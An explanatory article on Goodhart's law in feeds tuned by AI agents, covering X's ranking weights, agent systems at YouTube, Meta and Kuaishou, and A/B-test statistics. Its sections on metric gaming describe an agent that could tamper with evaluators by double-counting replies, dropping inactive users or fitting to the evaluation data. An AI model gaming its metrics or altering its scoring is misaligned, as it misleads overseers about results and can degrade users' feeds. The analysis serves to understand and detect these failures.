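# Goodhart's law in the automated improvement of social media feeds

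## What does a feed optimise, and what counts as gaming?

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a user sees on opening an app such as X, Facebook or TikTok. Software chooses and orders the posts for each user, largely by predicting what that user will do with each one. The company usually has a broader goal, for instance that people find the app worth their time and still think so a year later. Engineers can't measure this goal directly from server logs, so they optimise a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The proxy is most often some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and sessions.

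Goodhart's law is the warning that a proxy metric tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. Until recently, human engineers did all the work of optimising social media feeds. They thought of a change, tested it on some users and kept it if the metrics rose. Companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to write code and run experiments over many steps. In an improvement loop, the agent proposes a change, measures its effect and uses the result to choose the next change. Such a loop could become very good at raising its target metric (the proxy metric it is told to raise) without making the feed better for the people who read it.

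Whether that is likely depends first on what a feed optimises. X's is the easiest feed to inspect because X is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) noted.

### From a new post to a place in the feed

Suppose a baker posts a photograph of a loaf, and an hour later a user who does not follow her opens X. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code describes how the post could reach that user. Candidate posts come from two sources, Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder holds recent posts from accounts the user follows, so it will not supply the baker's post. Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. One neural network turns the user's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a similar list, and Phoenix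 retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

If the loaf survives, it goes to the ranking model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from the Grok model of its sister company xAI. The model gives no overall verdict on the post. It gives probabilities: the chance that this user will like this post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, report it, and so on. In the code of January 2026, codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counted eighteen such probabilities and a predicted reading time. X then combines the predictions in a weighted sum:

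Final score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights in a post's score, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, X then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and the score of a second post from the same author by 0.625. The system selects the 50 highest-scoring posts from a few thousand candidates, runs a final check for spam and violence, and shows 35.

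The weights became public on 13 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The weights multiply the predicted behaviour of one viewer, and the formula never counts the likes or reports that a post already has, so many users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points to a comment in the code explaining that the weights also make up for how rarely some actions occur. Reports are so uncommon that a small weight would leave them with no influence.

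X did not publish the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The weights also change between releases. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives a like a weight of 0.708 in a later release. In 2023, when X was still Twitter, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to the documentation discussed in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*. In August 2026 it was worth five reposts. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because the prediction models differ, but they do show that somebody has to choose how much a reply counts.

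A toy example shows how much that setting matters. It compares the loaf post with one by another stranger, who says home bakers are wasting their lives. The probabilities below are invented, the like weight is X's 0.5, and the example ignores every other action.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loaf | 20% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
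| The provocation | 4% | 3% | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The provocation ranks first with X's August reply weight of 5, but the loaf ranks first with a weight of 2. The order flips at a weight of exactly 4, although the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. Negative signals can also flip it. At a weight of 5, the provocation leads by 0.02. A predicted report has a weight of −234, so a chance of roughly one in 11,700 that the user will report the post is enough to erase that lead. The ranking then depends on how well the model predicts a very rare event.

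### A chain of stand-ins

A feed ranks posts by the weighted sum, but that is only one of the quantities a feed team tries to improve. A chain of measures connects the model to the goal, and each measure is a proxy for the next.

The training loss is the number that training directly reduces. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the user actually did, averaged over every post in the logs. If the model gave a reply a 3 per cent chance, the loss for that post is about 3.5 when the user replied and about 0.03 when they didn't.

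Engineers next compute an offline metric, a score on logged data, before any user sees the change. They might take pairs of posts, one that drew a reply and one that did not, and count how often the model ranks the replied-to post higher. The loss can change without this metric changing, even without any gaming. For example, if a model halves all its reply probabilities, its loss gets worse but it still ranks every pair the same way. Correcting the probabilities then improves the loss and leaves the offline metric unchanged.

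A good offline score may not carry over to real users, because the logs record reactions only to posts that the old feed showed. A new model will pick other posts, for which the logs contain little or no data. The team therefore runs a live experiment, called an A/B test, and watches a number such as replies per user. Even a real rise in that number may not move the north-star metric, the company's top-level measure of success in live tests, which might be the number of days per month that people open the app. For example, a small group of users who argue all evening can raise average replies without anyone opening the app on more days.

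The last link is between the north-star metric and the goal, and engineering further down the chain can't fix it. X provided a small example in January 2026. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that new users were spending more time on the app, while its owner, Elon Musk, answered criticism of the newly published code with "Yes, the algorithm sucks", as Social Media Today reported. Musk's opinion is not a measurement of what users think, and the two remarks may not be about the same thing, but they can both be true because users can spend more time on a feed without its quality improving.

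Because the links are separate, improving one can cause harm at another. If replies are a poor proxy for satisfaction, a model that predicts replies more accurately will find more posts that get replies but don't satisfy users.

### How a live test decides

In an A/B test a company assigns users at random to the old version (A) or the new one (B), waits, and compares averages. Random assignment matters because it makes the two groups alike in everything except the version and the luck of the draw. A confidence interval expresses how much of the difference luck could explain. With group averages *m*, standard deviations *s* and group sizes *n*, the usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is

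(*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>) ± 1.96 × √(*s*<sub>A</sub>²/*n*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>²/*n*<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose 100,000 users in each group write an average of 2.00 replies a week on the old version and 2.06 on the new one. The standard deviation is 6, because most people write none and a few write dozens. The interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.113 extra replies. It excludes zero, so the team would normally call this a gain, though the true effect could be from negligible to almost 6 per cent. With 10,000 users per group, the same averages would give an interval from −0.11 to 0.23, and the team could not tell the gain from chance.

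The "95 per cent" means that, over many tests, 95 out of 100 intervals built this way contain the true difference. Of 200 changes that have no effect, about five will still produce an interval wholly above zero, so an improvement loop that tests many ideas will accept some changes that do nothing. Even a very narrow interval only estimates the effect on replies, and cannot show whether replies are worth having.

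Teams therefore pair the target metric with guardrails, which are limits that a change must respect, such as a budget for computing costs or a maximum rise in reports. How strict a guardrail is depends on how the team treats uncertainty in the test results. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent rise in reports, and a test finds a rise of 0.5 per cent with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 2.5 per cent. A team that blocks only proven harm will let the change through, but a team that requires evidence of safety will stop it, because the true rise could be well above the limit.

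### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks, including the Bank of England, adopted targets for the money supply as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

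Goodhart made the observation in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, as Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts. He wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

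The best-known version is later and shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the spread of audit procedures for judging the performance of British universities. Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, in which a regularity *tends* to collapse, so some targets could hold up for years. Neither version gives a mechanism, a speed or a size, so neither can predict what will happen to a particular feed. On X, the regularity might be "users who reply more are more satisfied", which may well hold in old logs and fail once the feed selects posts for the replies they draw.

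### Four faults behind one number

Suppose a new version appears to raise replies per user by 3 per cent in an A/B test, but the team later finds that users are no happier. Four different faults can produce this result, though people tend to call all such cases "Goodharting".

Measurement error is a difference between the recorded value of the proxy metric and its true value. A new version of the feed may appear to increase replies when it doesn't, because chance put more talkative users in the new group or a logging fault missed some replies on the old version. Repeating the test on new users reveals whether the result was due to chance, and comparing the logs with the replies on the site reveals the logging fault.

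In over-optimisation, the count of replies is accurate, and more replies did accompany more satisfaction up to some point, but the team has pushed past that point. A single A/B test compares only two versions, so the team must test several strengths of the same change to see this. If replies per user keep climbing at reply weights of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, while satisfaction in surveys rises up to the test at 5 and is lower at 10 and 20, then satisfaction peaks somewhere between 2 and 10.

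A new version of a feed games its metric when it raises the number in a way that does not serve the goal. Breaking the gain down by source can reveal this. If most of the extra replies are to insults and to posts written to draw replies, and the users who saw those posts report no more satisfaction than other users, the new version has gamed the metric. Gaming overlaps with over-optimisation, because provocation may be the easiest way to get more replies once better ways are exhausted. But gaming can start with the first small change, long before anyone has optimised the metric heavily.

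Evaluator tampering is metric gaming that alters or exploits the scoring procedure. An agent could edit the logging code so that replies on the new version count twice, exclude inactive users from one average, or fit the model to the data that the offline metric uses. The feed may not change at all, in which case running an untouched copy of the scoring code on the raw records would show no gain, and the agent's edits would show why. Tampering can be hard to distinguish from measurement error, since a new version may introduce a double count by accident. If a loop keeps that version for its higher score and builds on it, the accident has become a way of raising the metric, with the same effect as if the agent had planned it.

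For the same reason, gaming needs no intent. A selection rule that keeps whatever raises replies treats friendly and furious replies alike. Codepointer infers the same from X's code for quote posts, where sharing a post to attack it adds to the score just as sharing it to praise it does. Bier, by then X's former head of product, confirmed the pattern for replies in an August 2026 post, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger for attention, and that angry replies had led people to see more of it. X has since favoured replies between friends. Bier's account is an insider's diagnosis rather than an experiment, and it concerns a feed whose weights human staff adjusted.

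None of this requires anyone at X to have wanted angrier users. In the toy example, the top post has a 3 per cent chance of a reply when the reply weight is 5, and a 1 per cent chance when the weight is 2. A loop that targets replies would keep the weight at 5.

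## How do AI agents improve a feed?

Google already has AI agents that set weights of this kind. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes those that tune Google Discover, the feed of articles and videos in Google's mobile app. One agent proposes new weights for combining the ranking model's predictions, another discards the weaker proposals, and a third prepares an A/B test of the rest, which a person must approve before it starts. The agents have to raise the company's main metrics while keeping secondary metrics above set minimums. In live tests of new weights at the ranking stage, two unnamed engagement metrics rose by 0.62 and 0.19 per cent. The paper reports its gains as statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals.

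Meta uses similar agents on the models that choose advertisements. Meta's post *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) introduced one that handles the whole cycle from hypothesis to analysed result. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, three engineers used it to improve eight models, a job that had previously taken two engineers per model. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent, which is most useful for the many ad models that rarely get an expert's attention. According to the abstract, the agent has human checkpoints between its stages.

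Three other systems make greater changes to the feed itself, and their developers have published more detail. An agent at YouTube can rewrite the label that the ranking model learns to predict. An agent at Meta changes a live video service every three days. Agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, write production code and revise their own instructions. All the figures below come from the companies that built the systems.

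### YouTube: an agent that rewrites the reward

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, divide the improvement of YouTube's ranking model into two nested problems:

θ(Φ) = argmin over θ of the training loss, under setup Φ

best Φ = argmax over Φ of *M*(θ(Φ)), subject to *G*(Φ) ≤ *C*

Ordinary training solves the upper line by finding the model weights θ with the lowest loss. The lower line describes the search for a setup Φ whose trained model does best on the north-star metrics *M*, within a limit *C* on costs such as training. A setup consists of the training algorithm, the network architecture, and the reward, which is the formula that turns a user's recorded behaviour into the label the model learns to predict. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro now do much of this search, which human engineers used to do.

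Two agents share the work through an experiment journal that records every setup they have tried, its offline score and any live results. The offline agent starts a new run each day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score finished models. A typical proposal edits about ten lines of a roughly thousand-line model definition. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates in the journal, starts live tests of the best ones, records the results there and ends the tests of candidates that have dropped down the ranking.

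The journal of past measurements strongly affects what the agents propose, at least for offline loss. Wang and colleagues compared versions of the offline agent on the task of improving the training algorithm, with six runs of 70 ideas for each version. An agent with the full journal, sorted by score, reached a normalised loss of −0.84 (lower is better), compared with 1.05 for an agent with no history.

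The offline agent scores a new training algorithm or architecture by comparing losses, which is fair because the label stays the same. A new reward changes the label, so the losses are no longer comparable. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. An agent that chose rewards by their loss could therefore score well by picking a label that is easy to predict. Wang and colleagues avoid this form of metric gaming by scoring new rewards on a separate offline metric, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos users went on to watch for a long time.

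To write a new reward, the agent first queries the user logs for behaviours that go together. One such finding might be that videos people share also have higher watch times. It then edits the formula and trains a model on the result. The reward that did best in live tests had the form

new reward = activity factor × (*A* + *B*) × *C*

where (*A* + *B*) × *C* is the earlier, human-written formula, with its terms withheld. The activity factor reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In the partly blanked-out code, it starts at 1 and shrinks as some undisclosed quantity grows. If that quantity were the time since the user last touched the screen, an hour of video playing to a sleeping user would count for less than an hour that somebody watched.

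A factor like that could bring the label closer to the goal, but the agent's stated objective in this role is to find signals that predict engagement. It can choose from about a hundred signals and combinations, including survey responses. However, the offline metrics that Wang and colleagues give as examples are long watches, retention and repeat consumption, none of which measures whether people were glad they watched.

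The online agent's prompt contains the guardrails. It lists the north-star metrics in order of importance and sets limits, such as a rise of at most 1 per cent in a third metric. The guardrails are instructions to a language model, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate code that would block a change that violated them. Engineers give the offline agent its initial research idea at the start of the process and review the live results collected by the online agent at the end.

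The published A/B results cover two surfaces, which are parts of the YouTube app with their own recommendations. Each change has one result for its surface and one for YouTube as a whole, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change | Surface | Site-wide metric | Surface metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm (RMSprop) | Main | +0.06% [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
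| Training four times faster | Main | −0.01% [−0.05, 0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, 0.13] |
| Training a further two times faster | Main | +0.01% [−0.03, 0.05] | +0.09% [0.04, 0.15] |
| New architecture with gates | Main | +0.06% [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14% [0.08, 0.21] |
| Refined activation functions | Main | −0.02% [−0.05, 0.01] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| New reward formula | Main | +0.05% [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17% [0.13, 0.22] |
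| Tuned reward settings | Main | +0.05% [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21% [0.13, 0.29] |
| New training algorithm (FTRL) | Other | +0.03% [0.01, 0.05] | +0.16% [0.06, 0.26] |
| New architecture (Wide & Deep) | Other | +0.08% [0.04, 0.13] | +1.10% [0.98, 1.22] |

Eight of the nine changes produced a significant gain on their own surface, but only six produced one across YouTube. The two exceptions were the second speed-up and the refined activation functions. This hardly matters for the speed-up, which was meant to save training time without hurting the metrics. The activation functions better illustrate how a gain in one proxy can fail to carry over to the next. They raised the surface metric by 0.12 per cent, but the upper end of the interval for the site-wide metric was a gain of 0.01 per cent. Users may have spent more time on that surface and less elsewhere on YouTube, or the site-wide effect may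 have been too small to detect. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a follow-up deployment.

The agent tuned the reward settings using live tests and no offline metric. Engineers had searched for several months without finding settings that raised both the surface metric and the site-wide metric. The agent found four suitable values in two weeks. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 per cent of all the surface's launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric, and 73 per cent on the surface metric.

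The larger change is in the number of experiments. Engineers had run between one and ten a week, and the agents run on the order of a hundred, for about $20,000 in language-model costs over six months. Wang and colleagues had to push the agents towards bolder ideas, because without explicit instructions to explore, the offline agent would propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11.

### Meta: a three-day loop with a fixed budget

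*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that acts directly on the live system. The agent first ran in a video service that Meta does not name. The service collects candidate videos from several sources, much as X collects posts from Thunder and Phoenix, and limits how many each source may supply. The agent adjusts those limits but does not control the ranking model that later orders the videos.

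In each cycle *t*, the agent tries to find

best *s* = argmax over *s* of *J*<sub>t</sub>(*s*), subject to *c*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) ≤ *B*

Here *s* is the full set of allowances, *J*<sub>t</sub> is engagement, *c*<sub>t</sub> is the operating cost and *B* is the budget. The subscript matters because the best setting changes as users and videos change. Azhar and colleagues therefore define success as minimizing the sum, over many cycles, of the shortfalls *J*<sub>t</sub>(best *s*) − *J*<sub>t</sub>(chosen *s*). Nobody can compute this sum because the best setting is unknown, so the agent has to work from what it can measure.

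At the start of a cycle, software reports how many videos each source supplied and how many of them led to engaged views. A language model receives these figures, its decisions from the last three cycles, their measured effects and an estimate of what its latest change did. It then proposes a higher or lower allowance for each source, within fixed limits. The model is prompted to judge how efficiently each source "converts operating budget into engagement".

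The model's proposal might cost too much, so a numerical optimiser checks it. If the proposal is over budget, the optimiser replaces it with the nearest setting that is affordable, an operation that mathematicians call projection. Suppose that three sources cost the same per video, the budget allows 300 videos, and the model proposes 150, 110 and 70. That is 30 too many. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest affordable setting takes an equal amount from each source:

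new allowance = proposed allowance − (proposed total − budget) / number of sources

The result is 140, 100 and 60. The model cannot exceed the budget, however bad its arithmetic is. But the projection doesn't account for what the videos are like, so a source whose videos get views through misleading titles counts the same toward the budget as any other.

The new allowances go live without an engineer's approval. A person monitors the agent's decisions and their effects, and Meta plans to gradually replace this supervision with automated checks, including limits on how much a setting can change at once. Each setting stays in place for a three-day cycle. The agent's memory covers three cycles, or nine days, so it would be hard for the agent to connect an effect that took a month to build up with the decision that caused it. Azhar and colleagues chose the cycle length and the number of cycles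 as sensible defaults and did not tune them.

The paper reports three rounds of A/B tests. The agent based its first proposal on a single window of statistics, and it produced a small gain in watch time and no significant change in sessions, which are visits to the app with at least one video view. In the second round, the agent moved more of the budget between sources but overcorrected, and the result was neutral. After several more cycles, it reached the setting that Meta deployed. In a test on millions of users, this setting raised watch time by 0.15 per cent and sessions by 0.16 per cent at no extra serving cost.

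Azhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent learns from its own results. That is plausible, since the agent had the neutral result in its memory when it changed course. But there were only three rounds, the second did worse than the first, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Unlike YouTube's engineers, Azhar and colleagues also did not compare the agent with one that has no memory, so the final gain could come just from trying more settings.

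Meta later let the agent choose separate allowances for different groups of users. For new users with little viewing history, the agent shifted some of the allowance from sources that need a long record of past behaviour to sources that rely on the content of videos and the current context. Sessions in this group rose by 0.23 per cent. The shift makes sense, because a source that matches videos to a user's history has little data to use for these users.

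In its second deployment, on another unnamed service, the agent had the reverse task of cutting costs while holding engagement steady. For each group of users, it chose among treatments that use different amounts of computing power. The heavier ones search more widely for posts and load more of them in advance. In the initial round, the agent saved millions of dollars a year in serving capacity on some user groups. It then extended the change to more groups, which increased the savings by 44 per cent with engagement "statistically unchanged". Azhar and colleagues publish no uncertainty range for engagement, so a small fall could have gone undetected. Running the language model costs tens of dollars per deployment.

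### Kuaishou: from 374 ideas to 10 launches

Kuaishou's system takes over the largest share of an engineer's job. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on three weeks in which three copies of the system, called workers, improved the main feed and the recommendations for local services. The main measure of success was time spent in the app for the main feed and revenue for local services.

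A brainstorming agent comes up with ideas by consulting records of past experiments, code documentation, user data and research papers. A validation step then checks each idea, and a person approves it, sends it back or rejects it. A developing agent writes the production code behind a switch that is off by default. An evaluation agent sets up the A/B test and judges the result, but a person has to create the experiment on the testing platform and authorise each step towards a wider release. The process has no fixed cycle, but each test must run for a minimum number of days, which Lao and colleagues do not state.

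The workers produced 374 ideas in the three weeks. Of these, 106 passed validation, 100 reached live users and 10 did well enough to qualify for a full rollout. Lao and colleagues sorted the 268 rejected ideas by cause. Almost 65 per cent failed because another experiment was already using the parameter they needed or because of a similar conflict, and 14.5 per cent because the system lacked the necessary data about users or videos. Only 1.2 per cent, or about three ideas, failed because of a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail or a likely null result. The true number of weak ideas may be higher, since each rejected idea was counted under only one cause and parameter conflicts took priority. Of the 100 ideas that went live, 90 did not earn a rollout, so validation seems to have tested mostly whether an idea could run, while the live metrics determined whether it was good enough to roll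 out.

Eight of the ten successes were in the main feed, where Lao and colleagues report a cumulative gain of 0.561 per cent in time spent in the app. They do not say whether they added up the results of eight separate tests or used a holdback, a group of users who stay on the old feed while everyone else gets all the changes. The two successes in local services brought in more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

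An AgentX worker ran 12 experiments at once and produced 1.1 launches per week, compared with 1.5 experiments and 0.08 launches for a human engineer. The engineers' ideas were better on average, with 5.1 per cent leading to a launch compared with 2.7 per cent of AgentX's. Their launches also seem to have had larger effects. AgentX's eight main-feed launches gained 0.561 per cent in total, or about 0.07 per cent each, while the figures for engineers imply roughly 0.2 per cent per launch. AgentX still gained 3.7 times as much app time per worker because it made so many more attempts.

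#### A veto with exceptions

The evaluation agent gives each experiment one of three verdicts: keep, extend or discard. To be kept, a change must raise its target metric by a set minimum and by a statistically significant amount, and the guardrails must show no unacceptable damage elsewhere. Lao and colleagues call this last condition a guardrail veto, but failing it usually leads to a second review rather than an automatic rejection.

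Each part of the business has its own guardrails, and the agent combines several metrics into one score for long-term value, so a rise in one metric can offset a fall in another. For example, if the score gave three points for each 1 per cent rise in watch time and one point for each 1 per cent rise in comments, a change that raised watch time by 0.2 per cent and lowered comments by 0.3 per cent would score 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3 and pass. These weights are invented because Kuaishou does not publish the real ones. The system blocks changes that do severe damage and sends those that do moderate damage to human reviewers, who can approve them if the gain is large enough. Lao and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a strict veto on every metric would reject many good changes because of noise.

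In one experiment, the brainstorming agent suggested favouring videos with a high "post-consumption value", a score *P* based on what users do after watching, such as sharing, saving or replaying. The developing agent multiplied each video's existing score by (1 + β*P*), where β sets the strength of the boost. In the live test, watch time per user rose by 0.034 per cent, which was not statistically reliable. The number of active devices fell by 0.023 per cent, and measures of the variety of users' interests also fell slightly. People sometimes share and replay videos because the videos are designed to make them do so, and the evaluation agent judged that the boost did not distinguish lasting quality from noisy or "bait-like" behaviour.

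This is the closest that any of these papers comes to reporting metric gaming. The agents' second version of the formula replaced *P* with *G*(*P*) = max(*P* − τ, 0), so that videos get a boost only for the part of their score above a threshold τ. It also varied β with how active the user was and replaced the underlying relevance score with one aimed at watch time. Total watch time rose by 0.071 per cent, more than three times the original version's 0.021 per cent, and Lao and colleagues report that the user-experience guardrails stayed stable.

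As published, the threshold, called a quality gate, depends only on *P*, the score that bait inflates. For example, with β set to 1, the original formula multiplies the score of a cooking video with a *P* of 0.25 by 1.25 and that of a bait video with a *P* of 0.60 by 1.60, which gives the bait a relative advantage of 28 per cent. A threshold of 0.30 reduces the multipliers to 1.00 and 1.30, which removes the cooking video's boost and raises the bait's advantage to 30 per cent. The new version changed three things at once, so the extra watch time may come from the switch to a score aimed at watch time. Neither test measured how much bait users saw.

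#### Agents that revise their own instructions

AgentX also contains a loop that improves the agents themselves. A language model reads records of an agent's past work and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, for instance that the agent proposed ideas without citing evidence. Another model edits the agent's instructions to fix the problem. The system then runs the old instructions *h* and the new instructions *h*′ on the same set of tasks, and an evaluator scores both. It adopts the new ones only if

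score(*h*′) − score(*h*) > ε

and a safety check confirms that the edit keeps within the agent's permitted tools and leaves the human reviews in place. The threshold ε is there to stop the system adopting edits that make no real difference.

Over five rounds, a brainstorming agent's score rose from 75 to 98 per cent. The accepted edits, such as requiring each idea to explain how it would affect the business, look sensible. But a language model awards the score using new criteria and tasks that it generates each round, so scores from different rounds are not strictly comparable. A proposal that a language model scores highly also may not work on users. AgentX's launchable results did rise from two in week one to five in week three. Lao and colleagues attribute the rise to self-improvement, but the system was also accumulating code templates and notes on past failures, and they ran no comparison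 to separate the causes.

The evaluator has a more reliable standard for judging the developing agent. It compares the agent's code with a version that human engineers wrote and approved, which the agent cannot see. The evaluator can still misread the cause of a failure. In one case this led to an edit to the instructions that lowered the score from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5. A side-by-side test of the old and new instructions revealed the drop, and the system rejected the edit.

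#### Offline gains that did not carry over

In a separate study, Kuaishou's agents reproduced 113 research papers on recommendation and combined ideas from the best of them into new ranking models. Of the 180 models that finished training, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public datasets. The team tested 22 of these on real users. Although all 22 had done well offline, only 5 had a positive effect in the live tests, and 2 qualified for launch. Those two raised the time people spent on live streams by 0.865 per cent.

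The agents in this part of AgentX work under stricter rules about evidence. Ordinary code reads the offline scores from the training logs, because a language model might invent a number. Each proposal must also state in advance why it should work and what the logs will show if it does. One new component raised the offline score by 0.0003, but the logs showed that it had stayed almost inactive throughout training, so the system did not record the gain. A one-line repair made the component active, and the gain grew to 0.0022. Requiring an explanation in advance would also catch some forms of metric gaming, since an agent would have to explain where a higher score came from. This rule applies to the offline experiments, and Lao and colleagues describe no equivalent for gains in live tests.

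### What counted as success

Wang and colleagues write that "the actual goal is user satisfaction" for YouTube's recommendations, and warn that a model can improve on a badly designed reward while satisfaction falls. Elsewhere they describe the agents' rewards as targeting "long-term user engagement", as if it were the same thing. They do not name either metric in their results, so readers cannot tell whether the agents raised satisfaction, engagement or a mixture of the two.

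At Meta, Azhar and colleagues measured sessions, watch time, engagement and serving cost. Kuaishou's tests covered a little more, including active devices, the variety of users' interests, and user-experience guardrails that Lao and colleagues do not list. When the agents retuned the last stage of Google Discover's feed, its diversity metric rose by 3.43 per cent and its two engagement metrics rose by 0.21 and 0.29 per cent. This shows that agents can raise engagement without making a feed less diverse. But diversity is a property of the posts, and people may or may not prefer a more varied feed.

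None of the four teams publishes survey results for a change it launched, or any other direct measure of whether users found their time well spent. None describes a follow-up months after launch. They report no confirmed case of metric gaming or evaluator tampering, but they don't describe searching for it, for example by breaking down the extra watch time by type of video. Without such a breakdown, the published figures don't show whether Kuaishou's users spent 0.561 per cent more time in the app because the videos were better or because some were more effective clickbait.

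## Why can a rising metric part from its goal?

Probability theory can show when a rising metric is likely to reflect progress toward its goal and when it isn't. Apart from some work on ordinary A/B tests, the evidence in this section comes from mathematics, small simulations and experiments on language models. None of it comes from a feed that an agent was improving.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a metric can break its connection with the goal.

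The regressional kind affects any inexact metric. The metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also favors noise that happened to raise it. Suppose a team tests several ranking formulas and keeps the one with the most watch time. That formula's test group may, by chance, have included more people with a week off work. The formula is probably better than average, but not as good as it looked in the test.

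In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the system beyond the range where anyone has observed the connection between the metric and the goal. Suppose that, among people who watch for 10 to 40 minutes a day, those who watch longer are more satisfied. A feed that gets people to watch for three hours a day takes them outside that range. The true relationship may be a curve that looked straight between 10 and 40 minutes, or a new factor, such as lost sleep, may have a larger effect at three hours.

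The causal kind arises when somebody raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. People who care about a subject reply more and enjoy the feed more. If the app prompts everyone to reply, replies will rise but interest will stay the same. An A/B test would not reveal the mistake, because the prompts do cause the extra replies. In the extreme case, somebody sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the marks on a test.

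The adversarial kind involves other people with their own aims. Once creators know that X gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, they can end every post with a question asked only to attract replies. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their scheme, changing the marks is causal if the person in charge does it and adversarial if a subordinate with different aims does it. Evaluator tampering by an AI agent could therefore be either kind, depending on whether the agent counts as a tool or as a party with its own aims.

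*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses under pressure, whereas regressional error makes a metric exaggerate real progress.

### The best of many candidates

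A simple model shows how large the exaggeration can be. Suppose an agent proposes changes whose true effects on a metric are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per cent, so most changes do little and half do harm. Each A/B test adds independent, normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071 per cent.

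The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. The best measured effect is therefore about 0.11 per cent with 10 candidates and 0.18 per cent with 100. To find what the winner is really worth, multiply its measured effect by the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

expected true effect = measured effect × (true variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

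The two variances are equal here, so the share is one half.

| Candidates tested | Best measured effect | True effect of that candidate | True effect of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109% | 0.054% | 0.077% |
| 100 | 0.177% | 0.089% | 0.125% |

Testing 100 candidates widens the gap between the measured and the true effect from about 0.05 to 0.09 percentage points. But it also gives users a better feed, because the true effect of the chosen change is 0.089 per cent instead of 0.054.

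The last column matters because statisticians define this "winner's curse" in several ways, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out. One definition compares the winner's measured effect with its true effect, which gives an inflation of about 0.05 points for 10 candidates. Another compares the winner's measured effect with the true effect of the best candidate, which gives 0.03. A team that wants to know what it gained from a launch needs the first comparison.

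The inflation accumulates when a company adds up its successes. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this problem at Airbnb, which launched features after successful experiments. According to *MUSE* (2025), a later paper on experiment design, they examined how adding up only the statistically significant results overstates the total impact, and proposed estimators that correct for this.

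The arithmetic behind the problem is short. Suppose a change has true effect *a*, the test's noise has standard deviation *s*, and the company launches the change if it measures above a threshold *b*. Averaged over all experiments, including those that lead to no launch, each one adds a false gain of

*s* × φ((*b* − *a*) / *s*)

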